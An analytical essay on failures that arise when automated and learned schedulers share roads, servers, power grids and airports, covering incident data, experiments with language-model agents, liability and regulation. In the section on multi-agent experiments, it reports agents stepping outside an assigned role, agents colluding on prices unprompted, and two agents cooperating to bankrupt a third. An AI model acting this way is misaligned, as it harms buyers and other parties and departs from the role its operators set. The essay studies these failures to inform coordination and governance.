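The count by Tang and colleagues comes closest to the definition of an interaction hazard, because it includes a failure only if each system behaved correctly by its own specification. The researchers read 55 public incident reports: 20 from Google, 20 from Microsoft's Azure, and all 15 that AWS had published in detail. Eleven, or 20 per cent, were interaction failures. These lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight also disrupted other services.

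The figure is imprecise because it rests on only 55 incidents. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 32 per cent. The definition also excludes systems that compete for the same hardware, so it would not count an overload like the one at the dock. The programs mostly followed fixed rules, and a single company usually ran them.

Tang and colleagues also give a figure of 37 per cent for open-source software. It appears to come from 39 interaction failures among 105 serious issues that an earlier study had already labelled as possibly involving several systems, so it is not a share of all failures.

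In one collection of 120 open-source cases, only 17 per cent concerned scheduling, resource allocation and similar control decisions. About half concerned data that two systems interpreted differently. One of the control cases involved Flink, which processes data, and YARN, which assigns it computing resources. Flink repeated its request every half-second, but YARN took longer than that to fill a large one. Each time, Flink added the unfilled requests to its next one, until YARN had thousands to process.

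Newer studies cover systems with learned components but do not give a failure rate either. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) covers 150 incidents from systems in which at least two AI components interacted. The incidents closest to scheduling were endless retries or deadlocks (6 per cent) and agents starved of resources under heavy load (5.3 per cent). Because the sample includes only such multi-component systems, it cannot show how often they fail. *Agent Mesh* (2026) draws on 147 incidents from one platform, diagnosed by the team that built it, and acknowledges that its records over-represent failures interesting enough to write down.

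*FAIL* (2024) used language models to analyse news reports of software failures and found contributing factors from outside the system in 38 per cent of them. Those factors need not involve another automated system, so the figure does not measure interaction failures.

Selective reporting can distort all these shares. Cloud companies typically publish only their most severe incidents. Suppose a company has 1,000 incidents, of which 50 are interaction failures. If it publishes 40 per cent of those, because they tend to be serious, and 8 per cent of the rest, readers see 20 interaction failures among 96 incidents. Interaction failures then make up 21 per cent of published incidents but only 5 per cent of all incidents. The published share can also be too low if engineers record an interaction failure as a bug in whichever system they changed afterwards.

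Incident reports also omit near misses and uneventful operation. If someone at Google had noticed the pending quota cut, the weeks of danger would probably never have been reported publicly. We also cannot convert a share of incidents into a risk per hour without knowing how many hours the systems ran together safely. Two companies could have the same 20 per cent share even if one had ten times as many failures.

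### What each kind of test can establish

| Method | What it can establish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | That a failure can happen under the modelled rules, and what makes it worse | The real systems may behave differently |
| Joint trial | How the real systems behave together in the conditions tried | It covers few conditions and soon goes out of date |
| Formal verification | That a specified failure cannot happen in any state of the model | The proof holds only if its assumptions do |
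| Live monitoring | What the systems now running are doing | It may find trouble only after it has begun |

Researchers can simulate thousands of disturbances that no operator would risk on a real network, but the results can depend heavily on a single assumption. The charging peaks in Hirth's simulations, for example, depended heavily on whether prices were assumed to respond to demand. Hammond and colleagues call for more open-ended simulations of AI agents and for studies of how well such simulations match real deployments.

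Joint trials can find mismatches that each developer's own tests miss. Tang and colleagues built a tool that tests Spark together with Hive, a data-storage system, and found 15 new discrepancies. The developers acknowledged nine of them.

A trial without a failure is much weaker evidence. If a failure has probability p in each hour, the chance of seeing none in n independent hours is about e⁻ᵖⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when pn is 3. So after 1,000 hours without a failure, a tester can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one failure in 333 hours. The depot's race condition occurs about once in 180,000 hours, so a tester would need about 540,000 hours to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. That is 62 years at one depot, or about three weeks for a company monitoring 1,000 depots.

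Testers can save time by causing faults deliberately. Paul and Nandy injected 23 kinds of fault into a test system with six components. They then added circuit breakers, which stop requests to a component that keeps failing, and the average number of components a fault reached fell from 3.8 to 0.4. This is strong evidence about that test system, but the faults came from the researchers' list of known failures, so the experiment does not show how well circuit breakers would work against unfamiliar faults.

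Formal verification can cover timings that a trial would almost never produce. A proof that one program never writes an old plan over a newer one would hold no matter how long another program stalled. But a proof about two companies' schedulers needs an accurate model of both, and it no longer applies if either company changes its rule.

Monitoring avoids this problem by observing whatever is running, but each operator usually monitors only its own programs. In the incidents Paul and Nandy report, engineers took an average of 12 minutes to detect a crash and 4.2 days to detect a failure in which every component still seemed healthy.

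One program can also hide another's errors by compensating for them. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. In some, one automated system compensated for another's errors and carried the aircraft into an unusual state, which made recovery even harder for the crew. Monitoring the shared resource as well as the individual programs would help, if someone can still act in time. Woods also recommends testing how well people and software coordinate when something disrupts work already under way.

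### The search for a confirmed accident

A limited search, focused on road vehicles, found no confirmed accident caused by learned schedulers belonging to separate companies. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because companies may not publish their software or logs, and an investigator who sees only one company's side may blame a single system.

The closest case, listed in the AI Incident Database, was a minor collision in Los Angeles on 27 December 2024. A Waymo robotaxi turning right hit a delivery robot run by Serve Robotics. According to TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024), Waymo's software had classified the robot as an inanimate object. The car braked hard and was travelling at 4 mph on impact, and neither machine was damaged.

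A person was supervising the Serve robot remotely, so the collision was not clearly between two automated systems acting alone. It may have been an ordinary error by one party, because the robot was crossing against a "do not cross" signal, according to the crash report filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The two machines were also steering themselves through a junction, which is only loosely a scheduling decision.

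Other crash records provide little evidence about streets that several automated fleets share, as long as people drive most of the other vehicles. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026 and attributed most of them to human drivers. In 48 of the crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

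The higher margins at German petrol stations are better evidence of harm from competing firms' adaptive software, but they were not an accident and their link to the software is statistical. The crash of 2010 is not conclusive evidence either, because the trading firms kept their programs' rules private. The case for hazards from learned schedulers still rests mostly on experiments, simulations and scenarios. Darius and colleagues, who built their own list of risks from scenarios, say research on systemic risks from interacting AI is only beginning.

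## Whether more capable schedulers make the hazard smaller

Many experiments with learned schedulers used models that are already out of date, and better models might avoid the same failures. A more capable scheduler should forecast demand more accurately and so can avoid busy times and places. If every operator's scheduler did this, overloads would become rarer, which would reduce the hazard.

This argument works well when demand does not react to the forecast. If supermarket lorries fill a warehouse dock at eight every weekday, a haulier whose software learns this can send its own lorries at ten, and everyone waits less. The argument is weaker when demand comes from other schedulers that are also forecasting.

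More capable models do not always forecast better. In their two-server game, Ezaki and colleagues tested whether 12 agents would try server A after it had recovered but while the status report still listed it as down. Under the standard instructions, no agent running GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 tried A. The researchers then added 69 words to the instructions, saying that A could recover once, at an unstated time, and would then stay up. With the more detailed of two report layouts, 99 per cent of Haiku's agents and 58 per cent of Luna's chose A. Only 21 per cent of GPT-6.1 Sol's agents did, although Sol used more reasoning. As a result, A received about 2.5 jobs on average from Sol's agents when it could have processed six.

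The researchers tested Sol separately, so the comparison is loose. In full runs of the game with a simpler report, the explanation cut Luna's missed deadlines from 60.9 to 6.8 per cent. Better knowledge of a resource can therefore help a great deal, but a stronger model does not necessarily make better use of that knowledge.

### A forecast that changes what it predicts

Suppose a charging site has 60 places and publishes a forecast, F, of how many cars will come. If drivers respond gradually, the number who come might be

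90 − F/2.

A forecast of 40 brings 70 cars, and a forecast of 70 brings 55. Only a forecast of 60 comes true, and it also fills the site exactly. A forecaster who knew how drivers respond could publish 60 immediately. One who published the last attendance figure each time would approach 60 gradually, with attendance going from 70 to 55 to 62.5.

If drivers respond three times as strongly, a forecast of F brings 150 − 1.5F cars. A forecast of 60 is still correct, but publishing the last attendance figure as the next forecast no longer leads to it. A forecast of 50 brings 75 cars, a forecast of 75 brings about 38, and the errors keep growing. If everyone comes when the forecast is below 60 and nobody comes otherwise, as in the simplest version of the El Farol problem, no forecast can be correct.

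More capable schedulers therefore reduce the hazard if they can predict how other people's software will respond. Those responses are much harder to learn than a daily pattern, particularly when the other schedulers are learning too.

### Seven small models sharing one resource

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) challenges the argument that more capable schedulers make the hazard smaller. In its experiment, seven agents each decided every round whether to use a resource that had room for between one and six of them. The agents ran six small language models of 124 to 410 million parameters, with two agents using the same model. Johnson ran all seven agents, but they represented devices that compete without a central controller, such as electric cars at a charging station.

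Each model read recent demand as a list of digits and predicted the next one. Outside code then calculated x, the probability the model gave to demand staying within capacity. An agent used the resource with probability

px + (1 − p)(1 − x).

The number p determines how the agent treats the forecast. At p = 1 it follows the forecast, and at p = 0 it does the opposite. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

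| Level | How the agents decide |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each uses the resource with probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents |
| 2 | Identical models, with p changing in response to results |
| 3 | Different models, with p fixed at 1 |
| 4 | Different models, with p changing in response to results |
| 5 | As level 4, but agents also form groups with similar values of p |

If demand stayed within capacity, agents that used the resource scored +1 and those that held back scored −1. If demand exceeded capacity, the scores were reversed.

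When there was room for fewer than half the agents, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 had the most. With room for only one agent, level 5 overloaded the resource in 91.5 per cent of rounds. When there was room for more than about 60 per cent of the agents, levels 4 and 5 almost never overloaded it. The overload rates of all five levels crossed when there was room for about half the agents.

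Grouping reduced overload when capacity was scarce and slightly increased it when capacity was plentiful. The agents typically split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. Johnson argues that this split limited how many could move together. He concludes that seven cars should run identical cheap software if they share two chargers, but varied models that learn if they share five.

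### What the crossover measures

Level 1 is simple, but its access probability depends on the capacity and the number of competitors, the two facts an agent most needs. It does not use a language model's forecast. At levels 3 to 5, the outside code uses the capacity to calculate x, but nothing in the decision rule sets average demand equal to capacity.

At levels 4 and 5, the agents' starting values of p are evenly spread from 0 to 1, so they average ½. If all the models made the same forecast, the average probability of using the resource would be

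½x + ½(1 − x) = ½,

whatever the forecast was. Average demand would be 3.5 whether the resource had room for one agent or six. We can compare the overload this would cause, if each agent simply flipped a fair coin, with the overload at level 1:

| Capacity | Overload at level 1, % of rounds | Overload with fair coins, % of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4 | 93.8 |
| 2 | 32.1 | 77.3 |
| 3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
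| 4 | 35.9 | 22.7 |
| 5 | 36.0 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 34.0 | 0.8 |

The coin flips produce a crossover at half the population without any learning or grouping. They also come close to Johnson's 91.5 per cent for level 5 at a capacity of one. He reports that average demand at level 5 stayed around three to four even when capacity was higher, so level 5's low overload partly reflects unused places. The coin flips are only an approximation, because the models' forecasts differed and p changed over time, and they do not explain the results for levels 2 and 3.

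Better forecasts would not necessarily have helped level 3. Its agents use the resource with probability x, the forecast chance that demand will fit. Suppose capacity is one and all seven agents make the same accurate forecast. Then x must equal the chance that at most one of them uses the resource:

x = (1 − x)⁷ + 7x(1 − x)⁶, so x ≈ 0.31.

Even though the forecast is exactly right, the resource overloads in 69 per cent of rounds because each agent acts on the forecast without accounting for the other agents doing the same.

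The scoring rule also rewards some outcomes that an owner would not want. With a capacity of one, if exactly one agent uses the resource, the group's total score is −5. If two agents try, they overload it, but the five that held back each score a point and the total is +3. Johnson reports that agents inclined to follow their forecasts won 84.2 per cent of rounds at this capacity under level 5. Only agents that held back could win during an overload, so at least about nine-tenths of those wins came from not using the resource.

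The experiment therefore supports only a narrow form of the claim in Johnson's title, that adding forecasts, learning and grouping can produce more overloads than a random rule based on the capacity and the number of agents. It does not show that intelligence was the cause, because it did not compare populations that differed only in how capable their models were.

### Larger commercial models

Mori and Johnson (2026) compared weaker and stronger models in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*. They gave three or four agents the capacity, the number of players and recent attendance, and told them to maximise their own scores under the same payoff rule. With four agents and room for two, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds. The smaller models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, did so in 53.8 per cent. If every agent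 had flipped a coin, the rate would have been 31.25 per cent.

Agents could achieve the coin-flip baseline, but self-interested agents would use the resource more often. If the other three flip coins, an agent wins half the time by using the resource and one time in eight by holding back. In the equilibrium where all four use it with the same probability, that probability is about 0.65 and the resource overloads in 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models came close to this overload rate, so self-interest could explain most of their gap from the baseline. The larger models did worse than self-interest alone would explain.

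It is less clear that their greater capability was responsible. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the two sets of runs may also have differed in the agents' personality instructions and in how the researchers added randomness. With three agents running large models and room for one, overload ranged from 25 per cent when all were told to be cautious to 89 per cent when all were told to be optimistic, a difference more than three times the gap between the larger and smaller models.

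Two of the paper's figures also cannot both be right if they describe the same runs. Mori and Johnson sorted agents by behaviour and placed 19 of the 20 from the four-agent runs with large models in a group of 42, whose members took part in an overload in 20.6 per cent of rounds on average. But an overload rate of 72.5 per cent, with at least three of the four agents taking part each time, would mean those 20 agents averaged at least 54 per cent. The average for the group of 42 would then be about 24 per cent even if its other 23 members had never taken part in an overload.

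The server test by Ezaki and colleagues is a cleaner comparison because it gave all five models the same prompts. When told that server A had recovered, Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did no better than the smaller Haiku. This supports the claim that greater capability can fail to help, but it is weaker evidence that greater capability makes sharing worse.

### When asking for more always pays

Forecasting cannot prevent an overload if an agent gains by contributing to it. In Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, five agents share a server that can supply 20 teraflops, a measure of computing speed. Each agent requests between 2 and 8. If the total is 20 or less, everyone gets what they asked for. Otherwise the server multiplies each request by

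(20 / total requested)².

If all five agents request 4, each gets 4. If one of them requests 8 instead, it gets 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. If all five request 8, each gets only 2 and half the server's capacity goes unused. Yet requesting 8 gives an agent more than any smaller request, whatever the others do. An agent that maximized only its own share would still request 8, even if it predicted the other requests perfectly.

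Huang and colleagues tested three versions of the agents' instructions for five rounds each. The first put the agent's own task first, the second put avoiding the penalty first, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. The server ran more efficiently under the second and third versions than under the first, but none eliminated the penalty. The agents received a report on allocations and reductions after each round, and some still refused to lower their requests. The experiment was small and varied the goals rather than the model, so it is evidence about incentives but doesn't show whether more capable agents would do better.

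Huang and colleagues compared two models in a separate warehouse simulation. One agent picked items from shelves and another packed them, and the packer lost points while it waited. As the packer, Gemini 2.5 Flash took over some of the picking in nine of ten runs, while GPT-4o mini, which they describe as less capable, never did. They count this as a failure to keep to a role, although the help could be useful in a warehouse. Departing from a role would be more serious between two satellites if one operator were relying on the other to hold its course.

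### Evidence that capable agents can coordinate

Some results favour the optimistic argument. Joint training cut the average cost of Qwen's supply chain by 40 per cent, and GPT-5.4 mini's agents crowded onto one road less when the model did some reasoning. Mori and Johnson cite an experiment by Takata and colleagues in which 20 language-model agents could talk to one another about going to a crowded bar. The agents formed social groups, and attendance still settled slightly above the bar's capacity, but this was much better than everyone arriving together.

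Reliable models can also make a simple coordination rule more effective. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a private random number and a rule that assigned a server to each possible number. Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly and completed an average of 7.46 of the eight possible jobs, while Luna did not follow it reliably. This kind of capability matters because an agreed rule would help little if the schedulers could not follow it.

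MIT Media Lab's *intelligence is in the interaction* describes a protocol that sends signals between agents before they make their next decisions. The project applies it to the beer game and to Fishbanks, a game about sharing a fishery. It claims that the signals change the group's behaviour without making any agent more intelligent. If so, a group of agents could get better results without better models.

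Agents that communicate do not always reach agreement. In one simulation by Huang and colleagues, three agents planned a cultural event. One wanted a performance at noon and another wanted silence from noon to 12:30. They still disagreed after ten rounds of negotiation with a fourth agent that only summarised their positions. In a version with an arbitrator, they agreed by the sixth round to move the performance to one o'clock. These are individual cases, but they suggest that agents may need a procedure for settling disputes as well as a way to talk.

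Agents can also coordinate in ways that harm others. In another simulation, three sellers that could exchange messages agreed on a price of 15 in the first round and kept it for all ten rounds, although nobody had told them to collude. In a third simulation, three agents competed for cheap computing time. One moved another up the queue, and the second did the same in return after working out that this would bankrupt the remaining agent. Both groups coordinated well by their own standards, but they left the buyers and the excluded agent worse off.

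### Capability, diversity, goals and commitments

Whether better schedulers reduce overload depends partly on what causes it. The nine jobs on two servers and the five agents sharing 20 teraflops need different remedies, as these calculated results show:

| What the agents have | Jobs completed, out of 8 | Teraflops supplied, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect calculation, but only their own goals | 7.29 | 10 |
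| Perfect calculation and a common goal | 7.40 | 20 |
| Assigned roles or enforced limits | 8 | 20 |

Better calculation would have helped most of the models in the server game, even if they had remained selfish. A common goal would add little in that game but would double the output in the teraflops game.

*Model diversity* is separate from capability. Agents running different models may make different choices, as the server game requires. In Johnson's experiment, when capacity was scarce, agents that learned did better if they ran different models than if they ran identical ones. But models from different suppliers can still respond alike, as GPT-6 Sol and Gemini often did when given the same identifiers. Diversity would not help in the teraflops game, where every self-interested agent has the same reason to request 8.

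Operators with different goals can still share well if they can make *binding agreements*. An agent that breaks a promise to request 4 teraflops gets 5.6 while the others keep their promises, so a promise alone is not binding. A contract with a penalty could remove the incentive to break it. The server could also refuse any request above 4, which would work even with very simple schedulers, but a fixed limit wastes capacity when only one or two agents have work to do. More capable schedulers could negotiate a better division, and the server could then enforce it.

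## Who coordinates, and who answers for the joint result

The owner of a server can refuse any request above a set size. When users share a road, runway or power grid, they first have to agree on who has that authority, or a government has to decide for them. There are four common ways to coordinate the users. A *central allocator* assigns each user a time or an amount. A *common protocol* is a set of rules that all the users' systems follow, like the one delivery drones use to book airspace. A *price* rises when capacity is scarce. A *limit on each user* caps what it can take, whatever the others do.

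| Method | Information needed | Incentive to comply | If communication fails | New single point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central allocator | Capacity and every user's request | Weak unless the allocator can refuse access, and users may exaggerate their needs | Users need a fallback, such as a fixed limit | The allocator |
| Common protocol | The plans of users who might conflict | Strong if everyone gains by following it, weak if breaking it pays | Two users may claim the same place | Any shared directory, or a flaw in the rules themselves |
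| Price | Capacity, and how demand responds to price | Strong if someone measures use and collects payment | Users act on an old price | The price feed, since one wrong price misleads everyone |
| Limit on each user | Capacity and the number of users | Weak without a meter or an automatic cut-off | The limit still works | None, if each user has its own limiter |

Suppose a resource has capacity 10 and five users each want 3 units. A limit of 2 each prevents overload, but when only two users are active, they get 4 units and 6 go unused. An allocator could give those two the 3 units they each want, and all users could fall back to 2 each if they lost contact with the allocator. A price can also prevent overload if whoever sets it knows how users will respond. If each user's demand falls by half a unit for every £1, a price of £2 brings total demand to exactly 10. If it falls by only a quarter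 of a unit, the same price leaves total demand at 12.5, which is over capacity.

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when a coordinator might set a limit or a price wrongly, a limit tends to work better if the harm from extra use rises steeply. A price tends to work better if the users' own cost of cutting back rises steeply. This favours limits for a transformer that fails when overloaded, and prices for a road that slows gradually.

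### Airport slots and road charges

At about 200 of the world's busiest airports, an airline needs a *slot*, which is permission to land or take off at a particular time. The airlines are separate companies whose planners use scheduling software. A coordinator allocates the slots twice a year under fixed rules, and an airline that uses a slot at least 80 per cent of the time can normally keep it for the same season next year.

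The coordinator needs to know the airport's capacity and the times that airlines want, but doesn't need to know how much each flight is worth to them. An airline can therefore keep a slot that a rival would value more. Trading can correct this, but slots can be expensive. In 2016 Oman Air reportedly paid $75 million for one pair at Heathrow. The 80 per cent rule discourages airlines from booking slots they don't need, but it can also encourage wasteful flights. When demand collapsed in early 2020, some airlines flew nearly empty planes to protect their slots until regulators suspended the rule.

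Airport slots are planned months ahead. On the day, a separate central system in Europe holds planes on the ground when a runway or a piece of airspace is too busy. That system was a single point of failure, and in April 2018 it failed for several hours. Airports fell back on fixed intervals between departures, a simple limit that needed no messages and kept most flights moving. Eurocontrol, the agency that runs the system, estimated that the network lost about 10 per cent of its capacity.

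Stockholm provides unusually good evidence on the effect of prices, because the city switched a road charge on, off and on again. During a trial from January to July 2006, drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor, depending on the time of day, each time they crossed into or out of the centre. Traffic across the boundary fell by roughly a fifth, rose most of the way back when the trial ended, and fell again when the charge became permanent in August 2007. The drivers were people who could respond to a published timetable of charges, so they needed no live price. Software that reacted faster might have crowded into the minutes just after a cheaper rate began, as electric-car chargers do.

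### When nobody made the difference

If coordination fails, someone may have to pay for the damage. Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened *but for* the defendant's conduct. Suppose a transformer can supply 10 units and four companies each draw 3. The total is 12, and the power fails. If any one company had drawn nothing, the total would have been 9 and the power would have stayed on, so each company is a but-for cause.

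If a fifth company also draws 3, the total is 15, and without any one company it would still be 12. None of the five is then a but-for cause, so on this test alone the fifth company's arrival frees the other four from liability.

The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart, Tony Honoré and Richard Wright developed a test that avoids this result. Under this test, conduct counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to cause the harm. Any four of the companies would have overloaded the transformer, but no three would have. Each company was therefore a necessary part of a group of four that was enough to cause the overload, so all five count as causes.

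The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, gives the same answer for three people who carelessly lean on a parked car and push it off a mountain, when any two would have been enough. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court used the example of 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff, when 13 or 14 could have done it, in holding that each individual case of Covid-19 had caused national restrictions. The case concerned insurance contracts, so it does not settle how English courts would treat a negligence claim.

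The injured party in such a claim also has to show that a company was careless, which is probably harder than showing causation. Drawing 3 units may be reasonable, particularly if the company could not know what the others were doing. In an interaction hazard every system met its specification, so perhaps no company was at fault. The claim is stronger against a company that knew the transformer was near capacity, or that broke a limit in its connection agreement. A contract can also make companies pay for their share of an overload without anyone proving fault.

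The companies then have to divide the bill. Suppose A draws 8 units, and B and C draw 3 each:

| Method | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only but-for causes pay | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| In proportion to units drawn | 57% | 21% | 21% |
| Shapley value | 67% | 17% | 17% |

Only A is a but-for cause, because the other two draw 6 units without it, while A and either of the others draw 11. The *Shapley value*, from game theory, considers every order in which the three could have connected and assigns responsibility to whichever company took the total past 10, which is A in four of the six orders. Dividing responsibility by units drawn is cruder but needs only meter readings.

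Splitting the bill in proportion to use covers the cost of the damage but doesn't necessarily discourage it. In the earlier example of companies that draw 3 units each, suppose every unit above capacity causes £100 of damage. Four companies cause £200 of damage and five cause £500. The fifth adds £300 but pays only £100 if they split the bill equally. Charging each company the £300 that its own use adds would give the right incentive, but it would collect £1,500 for £500 of damage. Deterring damage therefore requires a different charge from compensating for it.

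A dispute at PJM shows how contentious such sharing can be. PJM planned to buy 6.8 GW of new generating capacity to cover a shortfall due largely to forecast data-centre demand. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, objected in September 2026 that the costs might not fall on the customers who caused them. Howland (2026) reports in *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* that the US energy department agreed and wanted PJM to divide the costs using updated forecasts. Forecasts are an awkward basis for dividing costs because some of the data centres they include may never open.

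### Federal standards for data centres

The data centres that left the Virginia grid together had many owners, and grid regulators had treated them mainly as ordinary customers. National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026) points out that the Federal Power Act lets regulators do more, because it gives FERC authority over "all users, owners and operators" of the main grid when FERC approves reliability standards.

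In May 2026 NERC, which writes those standards, issued an alert about data centres at its highest level. It had examined 33,282 MW of operating data-centre load. According to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*, grid models could not predict how 77 per cent of it would behave in a disturbance.

FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), issued as an order on 16 July, made NERC's voluntary timetable legally binding. NERC had to file a first set of standards by 31 December 2026 and a plan for the second phase by 1 March 2027. FERC also expected rules for registering data-centre companies by the end of 2026. Six days after the order, Virginia had the largest loss of load to date.

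*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) describes the three draft standards as they stood in August. They apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more, including cryptocurrency mines as well as data centres. The first standard requires owners to tell grid planners which settings determine when a site disconnects, how long it stays connected through a fault and how it recovers. Owners must update this information at least every 13 months, and sooner after certain changes. The second requires operating data, a working line of communication and compliance with grid operators' instructions. The third requires time-synchronised records of faults and switching, and a process for choosing protection settings.

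These rules address the missing information behind the 2024 disconnections, when nobody had compared Dominion's retry times with its customers' dip counters. The records could help settle disputes about which sites disconnected first and why. But the first phase does not require any site to stay connected during a voltage dip. The *ride-through* rules will cover that, setting which voltage and frequency disturbances a site has to withstand and how it should recover. Meier reports that FERC and NERC's board both wanted the ride-through rules quickly, but expected drafting to continue into 2027. NERC's working group also planned to propose standards for reporting unexpected shutdowns and for studying what happens when clusters of sites disconnect or reconnect together.

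The 50 MW threshold may miss smaller sites that can disconnect together because they share a setting. The roughly 60 points of demand that disconnected in July 2024 lost an average of 25 MW each, though some may belong to larger sites, because the draft definition can combine several buildings and connections. A ride-through rule could even make sites more alike. If every owner sets its equipment to disconnect exactly at the legal minimum, a slightly deeper dip could disconnect them all. The rule would reduce this risk if it required sites to stay connected for as long as their equipment safely allows.

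Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reported that the standards had passed NERC's final ballot by mid-October. NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November. Texas RE, which enforces NERC's standards in Texas, estimated that FERC would approve them in the first quarter of 2027. On 16 November, PJM asked FERC to approve its own ride-through rules rather than wait for national ones. PJM (2026) says its rules would keep data centres connected during routine disturbances. The grid operators for Texas and much of the Midwest have taken similar steps, so a company with sites in several regions could face several sets of rules.

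The industry's main public objection came earlier, when the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, responded to the May alert by telling SAN that NERC's guidance should reflect what the equipment can do and should not single out one industry. The point about equipment is reasonable for older sites, whose backup supplies may need new firmware or replacement, and the working group proposed treating existing sites separately in the ride-through rules. The objection to singling out one industry is weaker where the rule concerns sudden disconnection, since data centres have repeatedly disconnected in large groups. The law firm Steptoe, in *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, warns companies of the compliance burden and a substantial risk of federal enforcement.

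FERC has also limited what a grid operator can impose. During power shortages, PJM wanted to cut off large new users first if they had not brought matching generation. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). One commissioner, David Rosner, agreed that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but said that state regulators had to make that rule. PJM can see the whole regional shortage, but individual states have the authority to decide who bears it.

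### Registers, licences and monitoring

Chiodo and Müller propose broader versions of these measures for algorithms in general: phased registration of systems, licensing for the people who develop and deploy them, and mandatory monitoring. They argue, in part, that fewer systems would mean far fewer possible interactions.

That saving could be misleading. If licensing moved 1,000 firms onto 500 approved products, their total demand would stay the same, but more of them would make the same choices at the same time. Registering every algorithm, even the simplest, would also be very expensive.

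A register for each shared resource would be cheaper and more useful. PJM started one for large loads on 12 October 2026. Utilities have to report customers who use large amounts of power at one site, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. This helps PJM plan, but the register doesn't give it the power to make those customers cut back first in a shortage. Planners also can't predict a joint shutdown from size and location alone. They need the control settings that NERC's first standard would collect. Any threshold based on single sites also misses small devices under common control. About 7,100 home chargers of 7 kW each can draw 50 MW, and one aggregator could start them all at once.

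Confidentiality is easier to protect if companies report to the resource's operator rather than to one another. NERC's draft asks owners for the expected uses of their computing equipment, which a rival would like to know, and for settings that could help an attacker. To check for most overloads, the operator needs a scheduler's maximum load, the signals it responds to, its delay and its fallback, but not its source code.

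Enforcement is easiest where someone controls access. A grid company can refuse a connection, and an airport can turn away an airline without a slot. A licence for a language-model agent that trades on the open internet would be much harder to enforce, because the operator could run the agent from another country or under another name. Monitoring has a similar limit, because an observer who sees a price spiral also needs the power to stop it.

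*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, organises the problem by who can act. Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls all the agents. Under *federated governance*, several organisations accept common rules. In *open environments*, no central authority governs the agents. By analogy, Amazon's address-updating programs fall under singular governance, the Dallas delivery drones under federated governance, and the booksellers roughly under open environments, although Amazon could have capped their prices.

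This is a useful first question for a company deciding whether to deploy an agent, because it identifies controls that the company cannot apply alone. But the framework covers only language-model agents and makes no policy recommendations. Its categories can also hide important gaps in shared rules. The Virginia data centres and Dominion already operated under common grid rules, which looks like federated governance, but those rules did not cover the dip counters. An operator also has to ask whether the shared rules cover the specific setting or signal through which the systems affect each other.

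### What rivals may tell each other

Sharing schedules would prevent many overloads, but competitors who share their plans may also stop competing. Competition authorities worry most about information on future prices, output and capacity. Two hauliers would probably face little legal risk in telling a dock when their lorries will arrive. If they told each other which customers they would serve on which days, they could divide the market. Airlines that agreed among themselves to cut flights at a crowded airport would reduce delays but could also raise fares.

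Until 2023, US authorities offered some protection for data exchanges managed by a third party, if the data were more than three months old and came from at least five firms, none of which supplied more than a quarter of it. The guidance was written for health care, though other industries relied on it. Even before the authorities withdrew it, the guidance would have been little help to schedulers, because they need up-to-date load data.

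A law can create a narrow exception. Since 2003, the US government has been able to call airlines to a meeting about reducing flights at a severely congested airport, and it did so for Chicago O'Hare in August 2004. The Federal Aviation Administration negotiated with each airline separately, so the airlines did not settle the cuts among themselves. It then limited scheduled arrivals to 88 an hour for most of the day. The exception covered one problem at one airport, and a public body made the final decision.

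A private intermediary can do the same job if it receives each company's plan and returns only an allowance. But using an outside company does not by itself make the exchange lawful. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that its software used competing landlords' private data to recommend rents. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would have to stop using rivals' private data when it calculates rents, and could train its models only on data at least a year old. An intermediary that allocates charging capacity does not need prices or customers' names, and its contract could forbid it to collect them.

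Combining companies' data may not hide their individual plans. If two companies charge cars on one transformer and both can see its total load, each can subtract its own load to find the other's. With ten companies, each can find only the combined load of the other nine. The intermediary could instead tell the two companies only whether they may increase their load, which protects more of each company's plan but gives its scheduler less information.
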